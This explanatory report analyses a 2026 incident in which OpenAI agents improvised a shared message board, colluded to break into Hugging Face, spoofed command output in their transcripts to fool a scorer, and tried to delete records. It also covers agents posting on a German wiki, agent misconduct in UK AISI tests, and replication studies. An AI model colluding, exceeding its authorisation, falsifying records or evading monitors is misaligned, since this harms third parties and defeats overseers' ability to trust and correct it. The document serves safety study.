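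Only a few explicit trades were found. In one, two agents each wanted to keep a modified program in the package store even if the agent itself crashed. One offered to watch over the other's copy in return for the same service, and the other agreed.

In most cases, agents posted what they had found, with no clear benefit to their own task. One thought it might be unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself when others had deadlines, though it also noted that nobody had told the agents to help each other and that the board was risky. Another considered whether a peer's success would raise its own score, then reasoned that helping would be altruistic and that it had plenty of budget. Some even volunteered for what the investigators call self-risking experiments, tests that could make an agent fail its own task but would give the others information.

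Some of this help could have benefited the helper indirectly. One agent considered researching an old software fix for a peer and reasoned that this would free the peer's time, which might lead to a method everyone could use. Indirect benefit cannot explain why some agents helped just before their runs ended. One of these agents set up a script to report on the scorer and noted that it would never see the result. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* reports that Cotra said in an interview that some agents helped even though they had solved their own tasks legitimately.

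In Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who was not one of the investigators, expressed surprise at the "degree of altruism". Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it benefits another at a cost to oneself, whatever the animal feels, and some of these cases fit that definition. The agents' own use of the word is not evidence of feelings, and neither is the "emotional check" that one agent wrote before agreeing to a risky test, because language models learn from human writing, in which people explain their choices in these terms. The more useful evidence is that agents recognised that an action would not help their own task and took it anyway.

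### Hesitation, and the failure to alert anyone

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that hacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked for such statements in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so they cannot say exactly how common the statements were. But they found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

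A few agents held back. One worked out that another agent was probably behind a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. A second had a key that would have let it reboot or delete the company's running machines. It decided not to, citing "huge ethical risks", but went on using stolen Hugging Face credentials. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has also said some agents declined to take part.

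The veto of an email to a dataset owner shows how specific these limits could be. The agent that wanted to send the email had wondered whether it would count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that objected thought it would. The objecting agent was named 38148C, which, apart from one capital letter, is also the name of the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset. If they were the same agent, it was willing to break into a company's servers but not to send a misleading email to a researcher.

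Sol searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. It flagged ten, of which the investigators think three to six were real. None of those agents tried to warn anyone. One saw exposed credentials and reasoned that reporting them was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." These agents did not look for a way to report, even though agents on the board had found several routes to the internet and at least one had working email credentials. Others reported to the board instead. One agent that found a private key in some logs called on its peers to contain the leak urgently.

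In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson offers a partial explanation for the silence. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so their peers' example may mostly have justified what they were doing anyway. An agent with stronger objections might never have searched the package store, in which case it would not appear in the transcripts. This makes it hard to say how much the group changed its members' behaviour. The same model might have been as quiet alone, or more likely to stop without "peers doing it" as an excuse.

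### OpenAI's explanation from training

OpenAI traces the cooperation to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the steps it took in successful attempts. When OpenAI trains a model with its official collaboration tool, agents do better by exchanging information, so the model learns to do that. OpenAI believes the habit then carried over to tasks where the tool was switched off. In rare cases, agents found another way to communicate during those tasks, and training reinforced that too.

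Training generally rewards the result of an attempt, and the scorer may not see how the agent produced it. If an agent passes with an answer that another agent left in a shared folder, training can strengthen the habit of looking in shared folders. OpenAI found the same problem with other kinds of cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the environment where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

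Training models to cooperate has an obvious commercial purpose. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would stop writing fixed roles for groups of agents and train models to coordinate instead, because agents working in parallel can finish big jobs faster. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible. To look for evidence of it, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from an earlier training run, one of those that produced the July research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

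This looks more like the result of training that rewarded useful exchanges than of training that rewarded any contact. It is weaker evidence of where the habit came from, because if the rate of contact was flat, agents must already have been contacting each other when OpenAI's measurements began. The most direct test would be a comparison model trained without the collaboration tool, but OpenAI does not describe one. All the evidence on training comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigation did not cover it.

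The training also differed from what happened in July. With the official tool, several agents work on one job, so helping another agent helps the job. The July agents each had a separate task and score. OpenAI's account explains why they might have looked for partners, but it does not by itself explain why they helped when it did them no good.

### Other explanations

The agents may have been seeking reward, meaning that training had taught the model to do whatever gets a pass. This would explain their interest in the scorer, their disregard for the rules and their pooling of tricks. It could also explain why some sacrifices were easy. An agent that has given up on its own task loses little by helping, and one volunteer reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". But such an agent could also just stop, so reward-seeking explains the helping only if the agents also had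 at least a mild tendency to help others.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that the agents' tendency to sacrifice their own reward to help others came from group rewards. Suppose OpenAI trained five agents together and gave each of them the sum of all their scores. One agent has a 10% chance of passing, and it can run a test that ends its own attempt but raises the other four agents' chances by 5 percentage points each. Running the test lowers its own expected score by 0.10 and raises the others' combined expected score by 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. Training would therefore favour the sacrifice when the sum counts, but not when only the agent's own score does. A model trained on the sum might keep making such sacrifices in an evaluation where agents don't share scores.

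When OpenAI trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, a setting called "team spirit" determined how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average. But in its account of the July models, OpenAI does not say how it divided rewards between agents. The post's argument also applies only to agents that submit their own answers, because a subagent that only reports to a lead agent has no score to give up.

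A reader's comment on the post offers a simpler explanation. If OpenAI rewards subagents when the lead agent succeeds, they may learn to follow whatever instructions they find, without working out whether this helps the group. The July agents would then have treated messages on the board as orders. Consistent with this, one agent that hesitated over a risky test reasoned, "We should obey collective."

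If group reward is the cause, an agent should make sacrifices when it expects the others to benefit enough, whereas sacrifices made out of obedience should depend on who asks and how hard they push. The comment finds some of both patterns in July. Many volunteers acted only after a recruiter had pressed them, but the first agents to set up trip-wires for the scorer did so without an order. The agent that had invented the trip-wire removed its own before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too great for the benefit. Direct orders probably do not explain why most agents joined, since only a quarter of Sol's sample mentioned an assignment or division of labour.

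Other explanations start from the fact that most of the agents were copies of one model. A copy can expect another copy to reason as it does, so if it decides to cooperate, the other probably will too. *Liquid intelligence* rejects this, citing public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. But it reports that models cooperate much more when they know they are playing themselves, which would support the idea. Either the reported result or the conclusion must be a mistake, so the argument is weak. The post also reports a small test in which Sol behaved almost the same as GPT-4.1-nano, a much older model, and takes this as evidence against special training for groups. The test did not include the research model behind most of the July agents, and a short game about money may not show much about how agents behave when they are stuck on a task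 for days.

*Liquid intelligence* favours the explanation that these agents barely distinguish themselves from one another. Training rewards the model, not any particular run of it, so it does little to teach the model to keep one run's goals separate from another's. An agent might then treat a peer's message as its own work and continue from it. This would fit how quickly agents understood each other's terse notes. It fits less well with the vetoes, the corrections of bad predictions and the digital signatures, all of which required agents to treat others as separate and sometimes wrong.

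*When models identify as a swarm* makes the related suggestion that agents learned from the board itself to see themselves as members of a group. Each message that mentioned a swarm would encourage the agents who read it to write in the same way. This may have strengthened the cooperation, but many agents were excited and ready to take part as soon as they found the board. It also cannot be the only way that agents come to help each other. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a study from two Californian universities in which agents tried to save other agents from deletion, although nobody had told them to and doing so conflicted with their assigned task.

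OpenAI could separate some of these explanations by training two versions of a model, one with the collaboration tool and one without, then giving agents of each version separate tasks and a shared store. If both versions cooperated equally, the tool would be a poor explanation. It could also train one version with individual rewards and another with group rewards. Researchers could test a finished model by keeping the information in a message the same while changing whether it is worded as an order, or whether the sender is a copy, a different model or a stranger. They could also vary how much the agent stands to lose by helping. An agent that obeys orders should respond mostly to the wording, one that trusts copies should respond mostly to who the sender is, and one that seeks its own reward should respond mostly to how much it could lose.

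Investigators could use the existing transcripts to answer a few of these questions too. Nobody has reported whether the few July agents that ran Sol helped the research model's agents as readily as they helped each other. Investigators could also check whether agents that had just read a direct request were more likely to take a risk than agents that had read the same facts without a request. OpenAI has shut down the research model, so the transcripts may be the only remaining evidence about it.

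## Attempts to alter or delete records of their actions

The July agents could compute their flags but expected a judge to reject them, so they tried to falsify their transcripts. Less than an hour after the main message board opened on 8 July, an agent posted that a formula in the public ExploitGym paper probably generated the flags. Another agent later captured the real flag from its target and found that the formula gave the same value. Greenblatt (2026), one of the METR and Redwood investigators, writes that the agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

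The agents reasonably, but mistakenly, believed there was a judge. The published benchmark includes one, and the July instructions warned agents that they would fail if they used anything but the specified flaw.

The agents had no easy way to discover their mistake. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted its flag, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents left trip-wires behind, but the most successful one the investigators traced revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

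The agents also thought the judge would look for the first place where the flag appeared in a transcript. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its computed flag, because they expected the judge to reject any later capture, however genuine it looked. Some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. All the agents needed to make a future capture look real, but a poisoned agent also had to remove the flag already in its transcript.

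Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for interest in tampering with the transcript itself. Sol found clear interest in at least 20% of them, or about 260 agents. The investigators think this figure is too low because Sol applied the criteria narrowly. Earlier searches found about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Many of these agents may only have considered tampering.

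### False results in new entries

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents got false command output into the record. In one test, the command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but according to the transcript, it printed "SPOOFTEST" and finished immediately.

The agents improved their methods over about two days. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent called GSTX[big] announced that it could add false text in front of a command's real output. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had altered a result. Early on 11 July, another agent found a way to hide the real output as well. Later that morning, agents could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least a dozen agents helped develop these methods.

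The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot. They found no agent that had used false output to fake a flag capture, which was the purpose of the work. DUPB, an agent that was not poisoned, asked GSTX[big] whether the first method could fake a capture. GSTX[big] said it could but advised DUPB to wait, because a failed attempt might show DUPB its flag and poison it. According to Sol's analysis, many agents were unsure whether the strongest method would fool the scorer.

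The methods also left traces, because the steps an agent took to set up the deception appeared in its transcript. The agent saw the same false output that the transcript recorded, so it could not use the methods to receive information secretly. But once the set-up was complete, a reader of the transcript could no longer be sure which commands had really run.

Testing these methods was risky for the agents. One agent's transcript ends about 22 seconds after it first altered a result, probably because it had broken its own environment. On the evening of 9 July, another agent warned the board to stop one experiment because all the volunteers had gone quiet. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, compared with at most four in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

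The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96. Sol's search missed several cases that the investigators knew about, including one in the transcript of the board's founder, PHASEONE10841.

### Earlier entries and local copies

Wijk and colleagues found that poisoned agents often tried to delete or rewrite existing entries in their transcripts. They found no successes up to 13 July, and no partial progress that came close to the methods for falsifying new results.

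Some agents hoped to make their containers reset, which would have removed the most recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of that period. A successful attempt could have erased the evidence of itself, so the lack of successes in the transcripts is only weak evidence that none succeeded. The board is more useful because messages on it survived a reset, and it shows a long history of failed attempts.

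Unplanned resets also removed records. The investigators estimate that these resets erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board from the transcripts. There is weak circumstantial evidence that experiments with false output triggered some of the resets. If so, agents may have accidentally destroyed parts of their transcripts, although their deliberate attempts to do so failed.

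Agents also commonly edited or deleted log files inside their own containers. OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so these edits did not change them, as the agents usually suspected. One agent that had just poisoned itself reasoned that the scorer "likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps". Another considered writing a complete false log in the hope that the scorer would prefer it to the real one, though the scorer read neither.

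Some agents tried to delete or edit messages on the board as well, and the investigators did not find one that succeeded.

### Where the two reports seem to disagree

OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs. But it says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate their tool-use records affected the logs that its graders or monitors "ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues say agents altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

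Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the ones the investigators received. OpenAI does not say whether they do, but the investigators guess that if it had run a judge, the judge would have read transcripts like theirs.

The reports may also differ in what they count as affecting a log. If a tool returns false output and the log records it exactly, the log is unaltered but misleading. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent had edited the stored records. If so, the reports agree, but OpenAI's statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because an unaltered log could still mislead a judge.

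Differences in scope don't explain the conflict well. OpenAI covered a longer period, and it supplied the transcripts in which the investigators found the false output. It also received a draft with their new findings a week before both reports came out, so it probably knew about the altered results. But OpenAI's statement covers only attempts it observed, and its examples don't clearly include false command output, so it may have been describing other attempts.

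Neither report discusses the difference. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing entries from the logs its monitors receive that match some of the 96 altered transcripts.

### Whom the agents meant to deceive

Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent explain why it wanted to manipulate its transcript, the agent was trying to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. This fits the agents' belief that an automatic judge would decide whether they passed. They had little reason to think about a person reading the transcript later.

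Agents also reasoned very often about getting past automatic security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Most of the examples the investigators saw were short-sighted, with an agent finding that a check blocked its next step and looking for a way around it.

The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted the companies under attack. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Another chose a particular stolen account to request access to a dataset because the account looked more established and so seemed more likely to get approval. A third considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the data it wanted, partly to avoid a "service patch". It may have been worried that people would notice the flaw and fix it.

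Sol may have missed or played down other cases. Its summary of the malicious change at Hugging Face did not make clear that the agent's description was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that Sol had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too serious, given that the other agents on the board had approved it. The search for deception is less convincing if the analysis agents accept such excuses.

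An altered result can mislead a person who reads it, even if the agent only meant to fool a scorer.

### Investigating with altered records

The investigators reconstructed most of what happened in July from transcripts, so false output from one command could also mislead them about other events. For example, the transcripts did not give the time of each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times, partly from commands whose output included the current time. They discarded times that did not fit the rest of a transcript and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. There is no sign that any agent falsified a time.

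Tampering is also easy to overlook. The investigators' first search for deception missed the altered results. They found the alterations only on their third visit, after following up an earlier search, and then searched specifically for tampering. If they had stopped after two visits, their report would probably have treated the output in the transcripts as real.

The investigators cannot rule out that they missed better tampering. They argue that the crude tests they found are far from tampering that removes its own traces, and that they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This is a fairly good argument for the days before 13 July, when agents were openly sharing their methods on the board. It would be stronger if the investigators had searched the board thoroughly for claims of success.

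The argument is weaker for later changes. By 19 July, agents had gained much wider control of OpenAI's systems, which might have let them alter older records too. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, and the investigators had no transcripts from the later break-in. They still think it unlikely that agents changed the board much, partly because the agents had little reason to.

Records from different places help investigators because an agent that falsifies its own transcript does not automatically change the other records. The investigators could trace a message on the board to the agent that wrote it, even when a reset had removed the action from that agent's transcript. Hugging Face also kept its own records, and its account of when it cut off the agents' access matches the transcripts.

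The chains of thought were especially valuable because agents often wrote down what they were about to falsify, why, and whether it had worked. After a test, one reasoned, "Whoa! ... command was spoofed!" Without them, the investigators might have mistaken some of the false output for an ordinary software fault, and would have had much less evidence about whom the agents were trying to deceive.

Sol searched all the transcripts for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. This was strange, since a judge with the full transcript could have read their reasoning too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training that scorers ignore its reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The agents may also have got this idea from the ExploitGym paper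 or from general knowledge of scorers.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of chains of thought to cover the training and testing of its leading models. The monitors also examine the agents' actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying result. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and agents that falsified their output and left the plan out of their reasoning would be harder to detect.

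## Similar cases and whether July was exceptional

OpenAI calls the July incident an outlier in which three things happened to coincide: ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from peers drew agents away from their goal. The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its commercial models.

OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that those safeguards matter a great deal. The rate of attacks on outside systems fell more than a hundredfold with a commercial product's instructions and software in place. (The company's report calls the product ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.) OpenAI also ran some of the July transcripts through auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

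OpenAI writes only that the rate "can" fall this far, and gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs. A low rate for one agent may also be too high for a large group, because one agent can post a stolen password for all the others. A hundredfold cut would leave about 7 of July's 700 attackers, and a single agent found and posted the Hugging Face credentials. But fewer break-ins would mean fewer messages encouraging others, so the rate for a group could fall further.

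The safeguards also protect customers, but the July agents were in an internal test. The test conditions were unusual for a commercial product but fairly normal for a test of hacking skill.

The July attack could be exceptional in its severity or in the kind of behaviour involved. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking others without authorisation, and told Reuters in September that a broader review had so far found nothing else of the same severity or scale. But OpenAI's chronology includes milder versions of the same behaviour. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed and used them to create a repository there. One agent then set up a web proxy on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has no evidence linking these events to the July attack.

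OpenAI found that two behaviours involved in the July case, cheating and probing off-limits systems, increased during training that contributed to the July research model. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights over its environment, changed the time and received a reward.

### The German wiki

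Another group of OpenAI's agents had spent weeks posting on public wikis, but the company's August report did not mention them. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers revealed the posts on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000, most of them on DSE wiki, a German-language site with only 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts carried 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), though one agent could have used several.

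The agents had to answer questions by looking things up on the web, usually five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then waited 43 minutes without knowing what would come next, and had 65 seconds for the second. An agent that already had another agent's answer would have a large advantage.

OpenAI had allowed these agents to read the web but not to write to it. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) explains that some old wiki software saves a change when a visitor opens a suitable web address. The agents could therefore post a message with a request that looked like reading.

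The agents first tried to edit a public test wiki on 11 May, one day before the first known message in OpenAI's package store. They first posted successfully on DSE wiki on 24 May, and for the next three weeks they mostly left lists of useful links. On 16 June they began to address one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around OpenAI's network restrictions. On 20 June, one agent posted a workaround, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. Agents also impersonated the site's moderators and tried to predict future questions by cracking the random number generator that they thought was used to choose the questions.

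On 19 June, an agent noticed that an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". Names on the July board also began with "zz", but there the letters put a message at the top of the list. The two groups used the prefix for different reasons, so the resemblance is poor evidence that one learned it from the other.

The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI partly because the agents said they came from the company. About half of the account names referred to it, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone could have used OpenAI's name on the wiki, so the visitor records were better evidence. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the site on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the board and stepped in. OpenAI later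 confirmed that the agents were its own.

The researchers could see only what the agents had posted. They did not have the agents' chains of thought, and did not know whether the task was part of training or testing. Some deleted pages are also lost, because the wiki does not keep very short edits.

They also could not tell how so many agents had ended up on one obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using the wiki, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. General knowledge could explain how the agents thought of the method, but not why they chose this site. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model without OpenAI's training, what kinds of software would accept posts in this way, its answers included early wikis and the software family that DSE wiki seems to belong to.

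Volunteers soon found more traces. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. According to Reuters, many of the investigators searched for text that matched posts on the German wiki. This method is good at finding more activity by the same group, so the dozen sites are probably not a dozen separate cases. It would also miss a group that wrote about other things.

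The researchers believe that the wiki agents were a different group from the July attackers. If so, the case counts against part of OpenAI's explanation. The wiki agents looked for one another and cheated together although they were not stuck for days, only short of time. Their tasks also do not seem to have been impossible, since agents were posting answers to them.

OpenAI's reason for not disclosing the case also counts against the idea that July was different in kind. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company wrote that it had considered the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared" and pointed to earlier publications on agents that used the internet in unintended ways. By its own account, OpenAI had seen related behaviour before the Hugging Face attack.

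### The UK institute's tests

Later in July, agents made by two companies took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

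Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's long effort to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. According to the law firm Steptoe, AISI's technical report calls the shared GitHub repository a "message board".

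The agents made the offer without being asked to work together. But they did not have to break out of anything to make it, and AISI had not told them to stay off public sites. The cooperation was also much simpler than in July. The incident report describes agents picking up what another had left, but no assignments, votes or division of labour.

AISI's explanation partly matches OpenAI's. The challenge was hard, the agent was persistent, and a faulty prompt in some runs made the agent believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions to solve the challenge properly. AISI's findings are about the incident in general, so they do not show whether the agent that offered to collaborate had a faulty prompt.

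The numbers are too small to estimate how common such offers are. The 10 runs may also not be independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left.

### Attempts to reproduce the behaviour

Experiments can show which conditions lead agents to contact one another. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt four steps of the incident with publicly available models and ran each step 64 times. In the first step, the agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 tried to misuse the package store to get online in all 64 runs, and left test files behind in 7. Reservations about hacking appeared in only 2 runs, while concerns about making up the data appeared in 47.

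Getting agents to ask one another for help was much harder. In this step, the agent needed a missing protein file, and notes that appeared in the store suggested that other agents had similar files. Few agents asked for the file, but far more did when the researchers added a line to the instructions telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents. This supports OpenAI's view that training for teamwork contributed to the July board, although one sentence is only a rough substitute for training.

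The researchers designed the experiment around the possibility that agents would ask for help, though nobody told them to. A program wrote the other agents' notes, and Slocum and colleagues say the result depends strongly on what those notes contain. Some agents broke into the service that ran the experiment, read the scoring code and concluded that posting a request would raise their score. The researchers excluded those runs, but the results would still include any agent that guessed the purpose of the test without reading the code.

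In a third step, agents had an impossible hacking task and a message board with notes from other agents seeking internet access. GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in only 2% of its runs, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% and often shared what it had found. How often a model considers other agents can therefore change sharply from one version to the next. If developers train models more for teamwork, the kind of message board that surprised OpenAI in 2026 may soon be ordinary.

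*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026, not the group behind ExploitGym) adds a control by rebuilding reported incidents offline in two versions that differ only in the suspected cause. In its version of the message board, 11 of 35 agents whose task was blocked posted requests, compared with none of 70 in the control. The samples are small, and the true rate for blocked agents could plausibly be between 19% and 48%, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. In other runs, 39 of 50 agents posted although a rule forbade it.

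This is better evidence than the July records alone that a blocked task can cause agents to seek help, because in July the agents that were stuck also ran longest. It also suggests that the unreleased research model was not essential. But both teams designed their experiments to resemble the conditions in July, so the results cannot show how often those conditions arise in ordinary work.

The security company Irregular lists conditions that make agents more likely to attack systems without being told to. These include freedom to run any command, obstacles such as an "access denied" message, and instructions urging the agent to find a way to proceed, which developers commonly add to improve performance. The list concerns attacks rather than cooperation, but it suggests that the combination of persistent agents and blocked paths may not be rare.

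Other evidence concerns groups more directly. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports on eight simulations by the company Emergence AI, which found that agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions. This result bears on July only if the agents had to find their own way to communicate. If they were given a channel, it would show that agents are willing to collude, but not that isolated agents will look for partners. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that agents began to cheat in a group that Google DeepMind set up to solve maths problems. Because DeepMind put the group together, this case doesn't show that isolated agents will look for partners either.

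### How far the cases share causes

Several incidents that commentators group with July involved no known coordination. *AI Safety* (2026) describes three in which Anthropic's models reached the public internet because of a configuration error, after being told they were in a simulation. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports another at Meta, where a model that had internet access by mistake exploited a flaw at another company. These cases are evidence that agents will go beyond their task, but not that they will seek out other agents.

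Experts quoted in the same article disagree about how much the incidents have in common. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic's and Meta's got online by accident, and AISI's had permission. The only common failure he sees is that nobody was monitoring the agents properly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, argues that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

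Both can be right, because Martin is describing how agents got access and Hobbhahn is describing what they did with it. The package store, the wiki and the GitHub repository all let one agent leave text that another would find. The agents in all three cases also stood to gain from help, because they faced an impossible task, a short deadline or a very hard challenge. Coordination therefore doesn't seem to require an impossible task.

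The German wiki is weak evidence about AI models in general, because it involved the same company and began in the same week as the first notes in the package store. OpenAI found that several of its models had learned in training to improvise channels, so both groups may have acquired the habit in the same way. The wiki is more useful for testing OpenAI's outlier claim, because its agents had a different task and kind of internet access.

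The UK case is the most independent of the three, because AISI is a separate organisation and most of the misbehaviour came from an Anthropic model. But it rests on one agent's offer and the few agents that accepted it. Anthropic may also train its models for teamwork in much the same way as OpenAI, in which case the similarity between the cases would partly reflect a common industry method.

On this evidence, July was exceptional for its scale and for the damage the group did, but agents sought contact with one another in the other cases too. No one knows how often this happens, partly because people found these cases haphazardly. An overloaded server exposed the extent of the first board at OpenAI, outside volunteers went looking for the wiki posts, and AISI noticed unusual traffic through an anonymity network. A group that exchanged a few answers and caused no trouble could easily have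 escaped notice.

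## When a group can do more than the sum of its members

Coordination between agents is more worrying if it lets a group do things that its members could not do separately. That could mean any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others:

1. The group does better than its best member would alone.
2. The group does better than the same number of agents working in isolation.
3. The group does better than one agent with the group's whole budget.
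4. The group does something that no single agent could do on any budget.

Budget here means the amount of computing an agent may use, usually counted in tokens. A single agent is one run, so an agent that starts subagents counts as a group.

Comments on July and similar cases mix these claims. Anderson argues that the message board made the July agents more capable because they used exploits that others had shared. This suggests that an agent did better with the board than without it, but one long-running agent might have found the same exploits. Wijk and colleagues go further, judging that the group reached some milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses" among their concerns in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a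 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute. They do not specify the individual agent's budget, so the phrase could mean anything from the group outperforming its best member to the group doing what no single agent could do, however large its budget.

When a group of agents outperforms a single agent, the reason is often that the group used more tokens. Epoch AI reports that an Anthropic research system with several agents working in parallel scored 90% higher than one agent on the company's own test. The system also used 3.75 times as many tokens, and one agent given that many might have done as well.

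### A worked example

Suppose a task needs three discoveries, such as a working login, a software flaw and a way to copy the data out. Each agent gets one try at each discovery, and each try independently has a 10% chance of success. An agent working alone therefore has a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of completing the task.

Fifty isolated agents do better than one only because there are more of them. The chance that at least one of them makes all three discoveries is 1 − (1 − 0.1³)⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

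If the agents share what they find, the group makes a given discovery unless all 50 agents miss it, so its chance is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The chance that it makes all three is (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)³, or about 98.5%. The group does better because the three discoveries no longer have to come from the same agent, even though no agent has become more capable.

Psychologists have used this arithmetic since the 1950s. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) reanalysed an experiment that Shaw had run about twenty years earlier. Students attempted three puzzles, including one about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Groups of four solved 53% of the puzzles they attempted, while individuals solved 8%. Shaw thought the groups did better because their members talked to one another.

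Lorge and Solomon tried two simpler explanations. In one, a group succeeds if at least one member could have solved the whole puzzle alone. On the first puzzle, 14% of individuals succeeded, so a group of four should succeed 46% of the time. Three of the five groups did, which is close enough for such a small sample. But this explanation failed on the second puzzle, which three of the five groups solved even though none of the 21 individuals did.

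Their other explanation divides a puzzle into stages. A group succeeds if it has at least one member who can do each stage, even if no member can do them all. If the stages are independent, this gives the same formula as the example above. For the first puzzle, they supposed that 15% of people could do both of two stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group of four would then succeed 61% of the time, including about 13% of the time when no member could have solved the puzzle alone.

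This is weak evidence about how the students worked, because Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to fit the results of five groups. But it shows that a group can have a large advantage without its members inspiring or correcting one another. Hoppe's *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* tested the model in two experiments and treated its prediction as a baseline. Only a result above that baseline would count as evidence that interaction had helped, and the same baseline would be useful for agents.

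### Superadditivity depends on the measure

Cooperative game theory, the study of what players can gain by forming groups, uses a function v that gives a value to every possible group. The function is superadditive if, for any two groups S and T with no members in common,

v(S ∪ T) > v(S) + v(T),

where S ∪ T is the two groups combined. (Textbooks usually allow the two sides to be equal as well.) The answer depends on what v measures.

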